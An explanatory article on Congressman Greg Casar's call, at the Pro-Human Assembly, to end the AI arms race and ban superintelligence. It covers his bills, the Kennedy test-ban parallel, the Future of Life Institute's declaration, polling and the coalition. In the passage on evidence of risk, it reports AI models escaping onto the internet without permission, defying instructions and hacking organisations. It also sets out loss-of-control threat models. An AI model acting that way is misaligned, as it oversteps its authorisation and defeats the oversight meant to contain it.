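# Greg Casar's call to end the AI arms race at the Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026

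## Who is Greg Casar, and what is the AI arms race he wants to end?

On 15 September 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for an end to the AI arms race, the competition between companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI first. He was speaking in Washington at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit advocacy group. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported his call in *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026). The speakers wanted to convince Congress to work faster to curb the impact of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). The following week Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability across most mental tasks.

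### A caucus chair in the minority

Casar represents Texas's 35th Congressional District, which runs along I-35 from East Austin to the West Side of San Antonio. The son of Mexican immigrants, he worked as a labour organiser and sat on the Austin City Council before he entered the House in January 2023. Two years later he became the tenth chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, according to The American Prospect (2025). He is also its youngest chair ever, according to NOTUS's *The Top House Progressive Says Democrats Need a New Economic Message*.

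The caucus is a voluntary group of more than 100 members of Congress on the left of the Democratic Party. Its members can draft bills together, agree on positions and bargain with their party's leaders, but they cannot bring a bill to a vote. Republicans held the House when Casar spoke in September, and the majority's Speaker and committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing and which reach the floor. The usual way around them is a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 of the 435 members sign it, so Democrats would have needed Republican signatures.

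On 10 August, Casar led 18 members in asking the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, as he announced in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). A committee chair could have called the hearings himself. Casar also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic that summer about security incidents involving their models, and his office said neither company supplied the information he requested.

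As a result of the November elections, Democrats will outnumber Republicans by 260 to 175 in the House from January 2027. Casar will chair the caucus again and meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, according to a Texas Tribune story in The Gilmer Mirror, *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus’ progressive agenda* (2026). If every member votes and every Republican opposes a bill, 43 Democratic defections will defeat it. The caucus has more than twice that many members, so it can block such a bill. Passing one is harder because the caucus needs the rest of the party, whose leaders are secure. Jeffries and the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, won their party leadership votes by large margins, as Solender (2026) reported in *Democratic leaders in Congress easily crush progressive rebellions*. Casar had backed Jeffries.

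President Trump, a Republican, also remains in office, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reports the Associated Press's count of 56 Senate seats for Democrats. With those and 260 House seats, Democrats would be 30 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Any AI law Casar wants therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

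### From prices and jobs to superintelligence

Casar first took up AI as a cost-of-living issue. His "new affordability agenda" included a ban on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses AI and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. His Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would bar companies from setting individual prices or wages this way. Casar told NBC News in 2025 that Delta Air Lines was already doing it, but the airline denied using personal data to set fares, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*.

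In February 2026, reports appeared that the Department of Defense was pressing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to drop safety requirements, including its bans on using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to command pilotless drones. In the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Flashing Red Siren… Congress Must Act*, Casar accused the Trump administration of wanting to spy on Americans without a warrant and let AI make life-and-death decisions without human involvement. He urged Anthropic to stand firm and other major AI companies to refuse such uses too, and added that the questions were "too important to be left to private companies alone".

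If one company refuses a customer and a competitor accepts, the first company loses the contract without limiting what the customer can do. Only a rule that binds all the companies avoids this. Casar's call in September applied the same reasoning to AI development as a whole.

Casar kept working on surveillance through the summer, partly because it offered him Republican allies. Semafor's *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026) described a plan to withhold renewal of certain warrantless surveillance powers unless Congress reformed them, a cause on which progressives and hardline conservatives had worked together before. Casar also wanted to close the "data broker loophole", through which the government obtains people's data from companies. Renewing surveillance powers is one of the few issues on which members of a minority have real leverage, because the powers expire unless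 Congress votes to extend them.

His most detailed proposal concerned jobs. On 7 August 2026 he introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act with two other House Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) sets out how it would work:

- A large AI company would pay tax on whichever is higher, the value of the tokens it sells or its revenue from AI products. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.
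- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no seller to tax. In that case the company running the model would pay, if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs.
- The money would fund a new Work Protection Administration. It would create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, through grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions.
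- If unemployment rose, the tax rate would rise too.

Casar's office also argued that the tax would help to cancel out the tax break companies now get when they automate a job. Employers owe payroll tax on a worker's wages but not on software. Its case for the jobs programme rests on a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could bring unemployment not seen since the Great Depression. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the proposal, said that if such forecasts are wrong, the tax will raise little revenue. She is only partly right, because although the tax rate depends on unemployment, the tax falls on AI sales, which could grow enormously without mass layoffs.

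In an interview on 6 September, reported by Common Dreams (2026), Casar discussed universal basic income as an alternative to paying for jobs. Elon Musk and others in the industry have proposed this regular payment to everyone. Casar said extra money and shorter hours would be good, but he objected to accepting unemployment of 10 or 20 percent so that a few people can get very rich. He compared the AI companies' owners with the robber barons of the Gilded Age.

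He had this politics in mind when he told an interviewer earlier in 2026 that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists". Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, quoted him as wanting the party to stand with working people who expect AI to enrich a few billionaires and leave millions poorer, "less safe and less free".

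Casar also urged Democrats to refuse campaign money from the AI industry. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the industry, spent roughly $8 million trying to defeat the AI-safety advocate Alex Bores in a New York congressional primary. Casar said consultants were advising candidates to avoid the subject for fear of similar treatment. At the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given the group $25 million, told colleagues he had no plans to give more. "The pressure is working," Casar said, according to Johnson (2026) in *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*.

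Whether AI populism wins elections is less clear than Casar suggests. He points to new caucus members who took Republican seats in western Montana, the Lehigh Valley and West Texas, and says that candidates ran on cracking down on "the AI billionaires and their data centers". But Democrats gained at least 44 House seats that year amid anger over high prices and the Iran war, so those victories are weak evidence that any single issue won votes. Before the election, Vicente Gonzalez, a centrist Democrat from South Texas, told NOTUS that a populist agenda would not suit his district.

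None of the measures on prices, surveillance or jobs would slow the technology down. The AI tax would even tie a public jobs programme to the industry's sales. A ban on superintelligence, however, is aimed at the race itself. It was already among the progressives' AI proposals when Semafor wrote about them in mid-August.

### Two races

One race is between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete to build the most capable model. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the sponsors of three state AI safety laws, starts from the premise that labs "race to create ever more powerful AI systems". The other race is between the United States and China, which compete for the lead in a technology that could bring economic and military strength.

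People inside the companies describe the first race openly. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee quoted by Common Dreams, said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He said they carry on because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing "other, less responsible AI developers".

These two motives call for different remedies. A lab with purely commercial motives does best if it races while its rival slows down, so it will race whatever the rival promises, and only a penalty will stop it. A lab that races because it distrusts its rival would prefer that both slow down, but it needs a reliable way to check that the rival has done so. If Marks is right that most developers have some of each motive, an agreement to stop would need both enforcement and verification, whether it was between labs or governments.

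Politicians cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI companies, arguing that limits on American companies help Chinese ones. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told Axios that the values of whichever nation "wins the race for AI" will dominate the technology. His SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. He also wants Congress to override state AI laws because, he says, 50 sets of rules could stifle innovation before it can compete globally. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip an earlier attempt to do this from a larger bill.

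Competition between companies also drives the competition between countries, because private companies build most of the models involved. When one American lab releases a stronger model to get ahead of another, officials in Beijing can treat it as an American advance and press Chinese companies to catch up. Those companies' progress then becomes an argument in Washington against slowing the American labs. This cycle can continue even if nobody wants it. It also limits what Congress can do alone, since an American statute can bind the American labs but not China.

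### What the racers are building, and how fast

The companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT was a frontier model in late 2022 but would not count as one today. Building a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A training run can occupy a data centre with many thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Compute is the most visible part of the race, and Casar told Semafor that local opposition to data centres was the "tremors of a bigger political earthquake".

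A lead in frontier models could become hard to reverse through recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops more capable AI, which can then do the same research faster. Suppose a model takes twelve months to develop its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 + 6 + 3 + ..., which never exceeds 24 months, no matter how many generations follow. Real research would not speed up so regularly, because experiments need compute and new chips take time to make. Still, the example explains why some people in the race think even a few months' lead could be decisive, and why others think the process could become too fast for humans to supervise.

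The AI arms race might lead to superintelligence. A system would qualify if it were far better than the best human experts at biology, programming, military planning and persuasion, all at once. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it does only one thing.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the clearest measure of the pace of AI progress. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks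 with checkable answers. Models still fail half the time on tasks of that length, and much human work has no answer that a computer can check, but METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

In a statement published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar said the world had gone in just four years from the first ChatGPT to models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". METR's figures support his point about speed, but they measure what models can do, not whether developers can control them. The speed is itself a problem for legislators, because there is time for about one more doubling between Casar's speech in mid-September and the start of the new Congress in early January.

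## What did Casar say at the assembly?

Casar told the Pro-Human Assembly that the AI arms race should end. Little else of his speech is on the public record. Neither his office nor the organisers seem to have published a transcript or a recording, and reporters focused on the unlikely pairing of Senator Sanders with Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), published by Bloomberg, describes several of the day's sessions but doesn't mention Casar. The *Press Releases* page of Casar's House office lists nothing between 2 and 20 September. His reasons are easier to find in other statements and interviews he gave around that time.

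### Four phrases and their speakers

Press reports contain four phrases that readers might take to be from Casar's speech. Only one of them clearly is.

- **"End the AI arms race."** Common Dreams attributed this to Casar in its headline and placed it at the assembly. Headline writers often shorten quotations, so his own sentence may have been longer.
- **"History-defining moment."** The same headline has these words in quotation marks, with no speaker named.
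- **The small planet.** Common Dreams summarised its report with a quotation about people who "still inhabit this small planet", breathe the same air and cherish their children's future. The summary does not name the speaker either.
- **"Closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections."** These words are Casar's, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, a report for Axios. Curi does not specify whether he said them on stage, in an interview or in a written statement.

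The small-planet lines are probably Casar's too, because the Common Dreams headline focused on him and the lines fit his argument elsewhere that month. But they would have suited Sanders just as well. In his own speech, Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*.

Casar's remark about the dam more likely meant that support was building than that legislation would pass soon. The House was due to leave Washington two days after the assembly and stay away until after the November elections, and Shepard and Birnbaum gave any AI proposal a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

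### The echo of Kennedy

Casar's small-planet lines come almost word for word from President John F. Kennedy's commencement address at American University, also in Washington, on 10 June 1963. Kennedy told the graduates, "Our most basic common link is that we all inhabit this small planet." He added that we all breathe the same air, cherish our children's future and are mortal. Casar repeated the first three statements in the same order and added "still" to each. He was almost certainly quoting Kennedy on purpose, because "still" refers back to 1963.

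Kennedy gave the address eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace, the Soviet Union and the Cold War. He called communism repugnant but argued that the two governments could remain opponents and still share an interest in "halting the arms race", because a nuclear war would destroy both countries. He ended that argument with the point that everyone lives on the same small planet.

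Kennedy then announced that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would soon begin talks in Moscow on a treaty to ban nuclear tests. In the meantime, the United States would not test weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. He conceded that no treaty could give complete protection against cheating, but thought a good one would still be safer than "an unabated, uncontrolled, unpredictable arms race".

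The line about air was close to literal in 1963. Nuclear tests above ground threw radioactive debris into the atmosphere, and it fell on countries that had no part in the tests. Scientists were finding strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in children's teeth. With AI the shared air is a metaphor, although borders would not contain a model that escaped onto the internet either.

The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, and the US Senate approved it that September by 80 to 19. The speech probably helped. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev praised it to American negotiator Averell Harriman. But the process had begun long before the speech. Diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the three governments had agreed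 to the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke.

The treaty was also narrower than the one Kennedy wanted. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground, because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to tell an underground test from an earthquake. Each country carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and neither had to give up any warheads. Kennedy had removed one shared danger, the fallout, but the arms race went on. Ending the AI arms race would be a much larger achievement than the test ban.

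### The danger is shared

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, the day the Washington Examiner published *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and formally introduced it on 23 September. Casar promoted it in interviews, including one on NPR the day before the assembly. Two of his fullest explanations are in undated broadcast clips on Grabien, a news footage archive. He describes the bill as already public in both, so they probably date from 3 September or later, and either could be from after the assembly.

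In the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar said superintelligence could put the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans" at risk. In one of the clips, Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pursue International Agreements*, he said the risk extended to people "all around the world" and described superintelligence as AI so powerful that humans can no longer control it or turn it off.

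That description differs from the usual one, which is about ability. A system could far surpass people at most mental tasks and still obey them. Casar's case for cooperation depends on this difference. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and the United States and China have the same reason to prevent it. But if the builder can control it, being first could bring enormous power, and racing looks more sensible.

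Governments do not know which of these is true, so they must weigh the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at minus 100, a loss of control at minus 1,000 and a joint halt at zero. For two evenly matched countries, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, so any risk of losing control makes both prefer the halt. A country that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning expects to gain 60 points if control is not lost. It prefers the halt only if it puts the risk of losing control above about 6 percent. Casar's argument is therefore weakest with a government that is confident of winning, and many in Washington believe the United States is ahead.

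As evidence of the risk, Casar pointed to the companies' own disclosures that their models had escaped human control or defied instructions. That summer he had written to OpenAI about a model that got onto the internet without permission and hacked another organisation, and to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models hacked companies. These incidents show that leading developers have failed to contain systems weaker than a superintelligence, which is a reason to doubt that they could contain one.

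In the other clip, Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons*, Casar said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had compared the danger of AI to pandemics and to biochemical and nuclear weapons. Both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention a ban.

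Casar was much less trusting of Altman about jobs. In the 6 September interview, Common Dreams quoted him as saying that ordinary people know Altman "is not actually out there to help you". Casar can reasonably distrust Altman on jobs and still take his warnings about AI seriously, since a warning about a product is more credible when it comes from the person selling it. Some critics of the industry, however, see such warnings as advertising because they make the product sound powerful.

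Casar also cited hundreds of scientists and "two out of three of the 'godfathers of AI'". The nickname refers to Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio have warned for years that AI could escape human control, the danger that Casar wants rival governments to recognise. LeCun has long dismissed the idea.

### Rivals have agreed before

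Casar answered the objection that rivals will never cooperate by citing the Cold War. In the clip about nuclear weapons, he said the United States first made rules against terrorists, individuals or corporations developing nuclear weapons on its soil. It then pursued "aggressive diplomacy with allies and adversaries", telling them that they did not want a weapon of mass killing developed either. He wants the same approach to superintelligence, and in the other clip he called the goal "nonproliferation".

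The events happened in that order, but not that quickly. Congress barred private parties from making atomic weapons without authorisation in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The test ban followed 17 years later, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, 22 years later. By 1963, the year of the test ban, the US government had built more than 25,000 warheads. The rules against private bombs did not slow the arms race, because it was between governments.

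A domestic ban would do more in the AI race than in the nuclear arms race because the American competitors are companies, but restraining China would still depend on diplomacy. The nuclear test ban is a closer precedent for that diplomacy than the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it restricted both leading rivals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and let the United States and the Soviet Union keep theirs. Whether either model could work for AI depends largely on whether compliance can be verified.

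### A ban at home, then agreements abroad

Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, a federal agency to monitor powerful AI "at every stage in its development", and international agreements. The bill would also use export controls to stop hardware, technology and knowledge that could help develop superintelligence from leaving the country.

Casar argued for acting at home on the grounds that the industry is barely regulated. In the bill's announcement, he said that cutting-edge AI "is less regulated than the average food truck". The comparison is fair for permits, since a food truck normally needs a licence and a health inspection before it can serve anyone, while no federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases a frontier model. AI companies do face other rules, including the state AI safety laws.

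Casar again turned to nuclear law for the penalties, calling the bill "directly modeled" on it. He said nuclear law provides a "corporate death penalty", meaning that the government shuts down a company that tries to develop a nuclear weapon, and up to 20 years in prison for the people involved. The Atomic Energy Act now sets longer prison terms than he described, with a minimum of 25 years for anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authorisation.

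Kennedy's 1963 promise to refrain from atmospheric tests was more cautious than the American ban Casar proposed, in that it held only as long as other countries also refrained. In the two clips, Casar attached no such condition to the ban. That makes the ban easier to explain and a clearer sign of good faith, but it leaves him more open to the criticism that China would carry on.

The slogan "end the AI arms race" also covers two different requests, a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until federal testing and oversight are in place. NPR put the pause in the title of its interview, Fadel's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). A pause would suspend the race, which could resume once the government had its tests ready. A ban would stop companies from competing to build superintelligence but leave them free to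 compete over everything short of it. How much of the race would end therefore depends on what the law prohibits.

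## What was the Pro-Human Assembly, and who was behind it?

The Pro-Human Assembly was a one-day meeting in Washington for people who want stronger rules on AI but disagree about much else. It brought together union leaders, clergy, actors, AI researchers, politicians from both parties, and parents whose children had died after talking to chatbots. The Future of Life Institute had been building this coalition since at least January 2026, when it held a closed meeting in New Orleans, and it published the coalition's principles in March.

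### The Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with four others, including the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, now its chief executive, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The institute says its mission is to steer technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". It lobbies governments, funds research, publishes safety grades for AI companies and promotes an international agreement on AI.

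Hardin (2026) writes in the press release *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that the institute has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and is the world's oldest and largest AI think tank. The institute is probably not the oldest, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California dates from 2000.

Much of the institute's money came from two technology entrepreneurs. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it digital coins then worth roughly $665 million. Buterin's gift means the institute does not need money from the AI companies it criticises. Musk's support is more awkward because he has since become an AI developer.

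The institute became known for its open letters. In March 2023 it asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. No leading lab paused, though more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

That letter also drew the best-known criticism of the institute. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers replied that it focused on imaginary future minds and neglected harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic media. The institute's demands weaken the charge that such warnings are hype for the industry, a charge that also appears in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), because a company gains little from publicity that leads to a ban on its main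 project. The complaint about present harms was fairer, and the institute's later campaigns gave those harms much more attention.

### From New Orleans to the declaration

In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety described it in *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, were among the first to sign. It was unusual for people with such different politics to sign the same statement, and the institute set out to build a movement from the signatories.

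It invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. None of them knew who else was coming until they entered the room, according to a press account excerpted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Church leaders and conservative academics were in the room with union representatives, and progressives who had recruited Sanders to run for president sat near Trump supporters from the media. Keeping the guest list secret made it harder for anyone to decline because of who else was invited.

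The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dates the meeting to 26 to 28 January. The press account places it in early January, but the declaration's dates are more likely to be right because they come from the organisers. Participants had drafted the text at several workshops. The institute finalised it after the New Orleans group ratified it, and published it on 4 March.

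The declaration opens by rejecting a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and positions of authority. It has 33 principles in five groups:

- **Keeping Humans in Charge.** Operators must be able to shut down powerful AI promptly. Developers must not build AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
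- **Avoiding Concentration of Power.** Governments should not bail out AI companies or exempt them from oversight, and changes to work and civic life need democratic support.
- **Protecting the Human Experience.** Companies must test chatbots for harms such as increased suicidal thinking before release, label realistic AI-generated content and not exploit children's emotional attachment.
- **Human Agency and Liberty.** AI must not have legal personhood. People should be able to delete their personal data, including from the sets used to train AI.
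- **Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies.** Developers bear legal liability for defects. Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children.

The principle closest to Casar's call is in the first group, under the heading "No Superintelligence Race". It states that development of superintelligence "should be prohibited" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This is an open-ended pause rather than a permanent ban. The declaration does not define superintelligence.

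The wording closely follows the 2025 statement, but one small change makes the test easier to pass. The 2025 statement required a consensus that superintelligence *will* be done safely. The new version would be satisfied if scientists agreed that a safe method exists, even if they expected a company in a hurry to ignore it.

The declaration does not mention China, treaties or export controls, and it names no authority to enforce the prohibition. The institute favours an international agreement, so China was probably left out to get everyone to sign.

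### Who signed, and what they agreed to

The online version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) listed 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories by 5 December 2026. The individuals include Bannon, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Yoshua Bengio, one of the "godfathers of AI" Casar cited. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, also signed, although in 2023 she had criticised warnings of human extinction as a distraction from present harms. Her signature suggests that the principles on liability, privacy and company power persuaded some of the institute's old critics.

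The number of organisations is less impressive than it sounds, because the published list repeats several names and includes a travel website and a sports photography business. It also includes two unions with large memberships, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Signatories also commit to less than the 33 principles suggest, because the institute's document specifies that they agree with the "spirit" of the principles. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, signed although he had announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025. He describes its goal as "humanist superintelligence", which would remain under human control. He could accept the principle if he expects to meet its conditions, but many other signatories want to stop this kind of project.

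Some organisations had reservations about the declaration. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology governance, wrote that the provisions on liability and competition needed more detail. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, issued a separate statement calling work "an essential element of human dignity" and asking for stronger bargaining rights and a voice for workers in AI research. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Jobs are the unions' main concern about AI, but the declaration covers them mainly in general principles about shared prosperity and democratic decisions.

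### What the institute's poll measured

The institute published a poll with the declaration. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of opposing statements (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). In the main pair, Statement A described AI that serves people and does not replace them. Humans would stay in charge, society would prevent concentrated power, children and relationships would be protected, privacy rights would be strong and companies would answer for harm. Statement B described fast progress without heavy rules, in which engineering and real-world testing would provide most of the safety and markets would decide what works.

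Statement A won by 80 percent to 10, with the rest unsure. Among Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 89 percent chose it, as did 73 percent of Trump's. Only 14 percent of Trump's voters chose Statement B.

The poll's margin of error was 4.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, mainly because the institute weighted some answers much more heavily than others. A 70-point lead is still too large to be explained by chance.

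The wording is a bigger problem. Statement A combines at least five popular ideas, so a voter who cares only about protecting children has to choose it even if she wants AI companies to move fast. It also mentions no downside, so voters choosing between the two statements did not have to weigh human control against slower medical research or a Chinese lead. The institute wrote the principles, chose the questions and wanted to show politicians that the principles were popular, so it had a reason to prefer questions like these.

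An independent survey that asked a better question found almost the same split, which confirms that support for safety rules is broad. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to outcompete China in AI, so its interest was opposed to the institute's.

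Support for a ban on superintelligence is less certain. In the institute's poll, 69 percent agreed with the declaration's principle on superintelligence and 9 percent disagreed, but few people would object to waiting until something is safe. Gallup's respondents chose rules that might slow AI down, which is milder than a ban. Most of them also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Neither survey included the question that would test Casar's call, which is whether Americans would stop if China might not.

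People in the coalition have also cited a more dramatic figure, 95 percent. Aguirre told the New Orleans meeting that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulation, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. Sanders said that spring that 95 percent of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. Both were probably referring to a 2025 poll by the institute in which only 5 percent backed fast, unregulated development. Subtracting that 5 percent from 100 counts undecided respondents as opponents.

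### The day in Washington

The institute says more than 650 people attended the assembly. This is consistent with The New York Times, which, according to Stan, reported several hundred.

The speakers had even more varied backgrounds than the guests in New Orleans. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Casar and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, alongside Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. The other scheduled speakers included Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco; Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals; the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt; and Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic over safety fears.

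Many of them came because of a particular harm. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, wanted elected officials to consider safety as important as innovation. Her example of progress was an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was urging Congress to protect children from AI and social media.

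Judd told CNN that she agreed with Bannon and Sanders but wanted more attention to the use of AI for sexual violence against women and children. Bannon once mocked her in a video when she considered running for the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Hollywood star slaps down 'crazy' Trump* (2026).

Congress could do everything Weingarten and Garcia asked without slowing the development of frontier models. Sanders and Bannon were more ambitious.

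### What Sanders and Bannon asked for

Sanders spoke first, saying, "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes." He warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs and accused Congress of being "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. His proposed treaty with China would pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He also challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums) that oppose candidates who want serious limits on AI.

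Bannon followed him and was just as hostile to the companies. "The American citizens are not gonna be supplicants to the oligarchs anymore," he said, according to Curi. Both men want tougher restrictions on AI and think a few very rich people have too much control over a technology that could harm everyone else. Bannon's agreement on those two points supported Sanders's argument that regulating AI belonged to neither left nor right.

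Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply on China. Sanders argued that AI would not respect borders or nationality, so Americans cannot be safe unless China stops too. Bannon treated China itself as a threat and wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. He would cut off China's access to American chips, stop the theft of American technology and have universities reject Chinese students.

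Washington could adopt parts of both plans, but not both in full. The United States restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed the test ban treaty, and the Sanders-Casar bill itself includes export controls. But Bannon's quarantine covers people as well as chips. In April, Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together to discuss cooperation on AI safety. The two countries would need such contacts to settle what a treaty should prohibit and how to check compliance, and a full quarantine would end most of them.

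They also disagreed about who should act. Sanders was about to introduce his bill with Casar, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said, "This is going to have to be executive action." An executive order would be faster, since a president can sign one in a day, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. An order also cannot create new crimes, so the prison terms Casar wants would need an act of Congress.

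Both plans also depended on Trump. Only a president can negotiate the treaty Sanders wanted or sign the orders Bannon wanted, and Trump had just dismissed the dangers of AI as a hoax. Bannon, a former adviser with a large audience among Trump's voters, had a better chance of changing his mind than Sanders, who had called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing" in the speech asking him for a treaty.

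### How strong is the coalition?

Tegmark had been joking since the spring about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). The coalition's breadth makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the cause as partisan, because a Republican who votes for AI rules can point to evangelical leaders and Bannon, and a Democrat to the unions. It also lets the institute work with governments that would never invite Sanders. In March, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the institute on harm from chatbots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *What does it mean to be "pro-human"?*.

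The best evidence of its power is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 against blocking state AI laws. Blackburn sponsored the amendment, and Bannon had campaigned for the same result from outside Congress. Senators on the left and right opposed the block for different reasons, but they did not need to agree on an alternative to defeat it.

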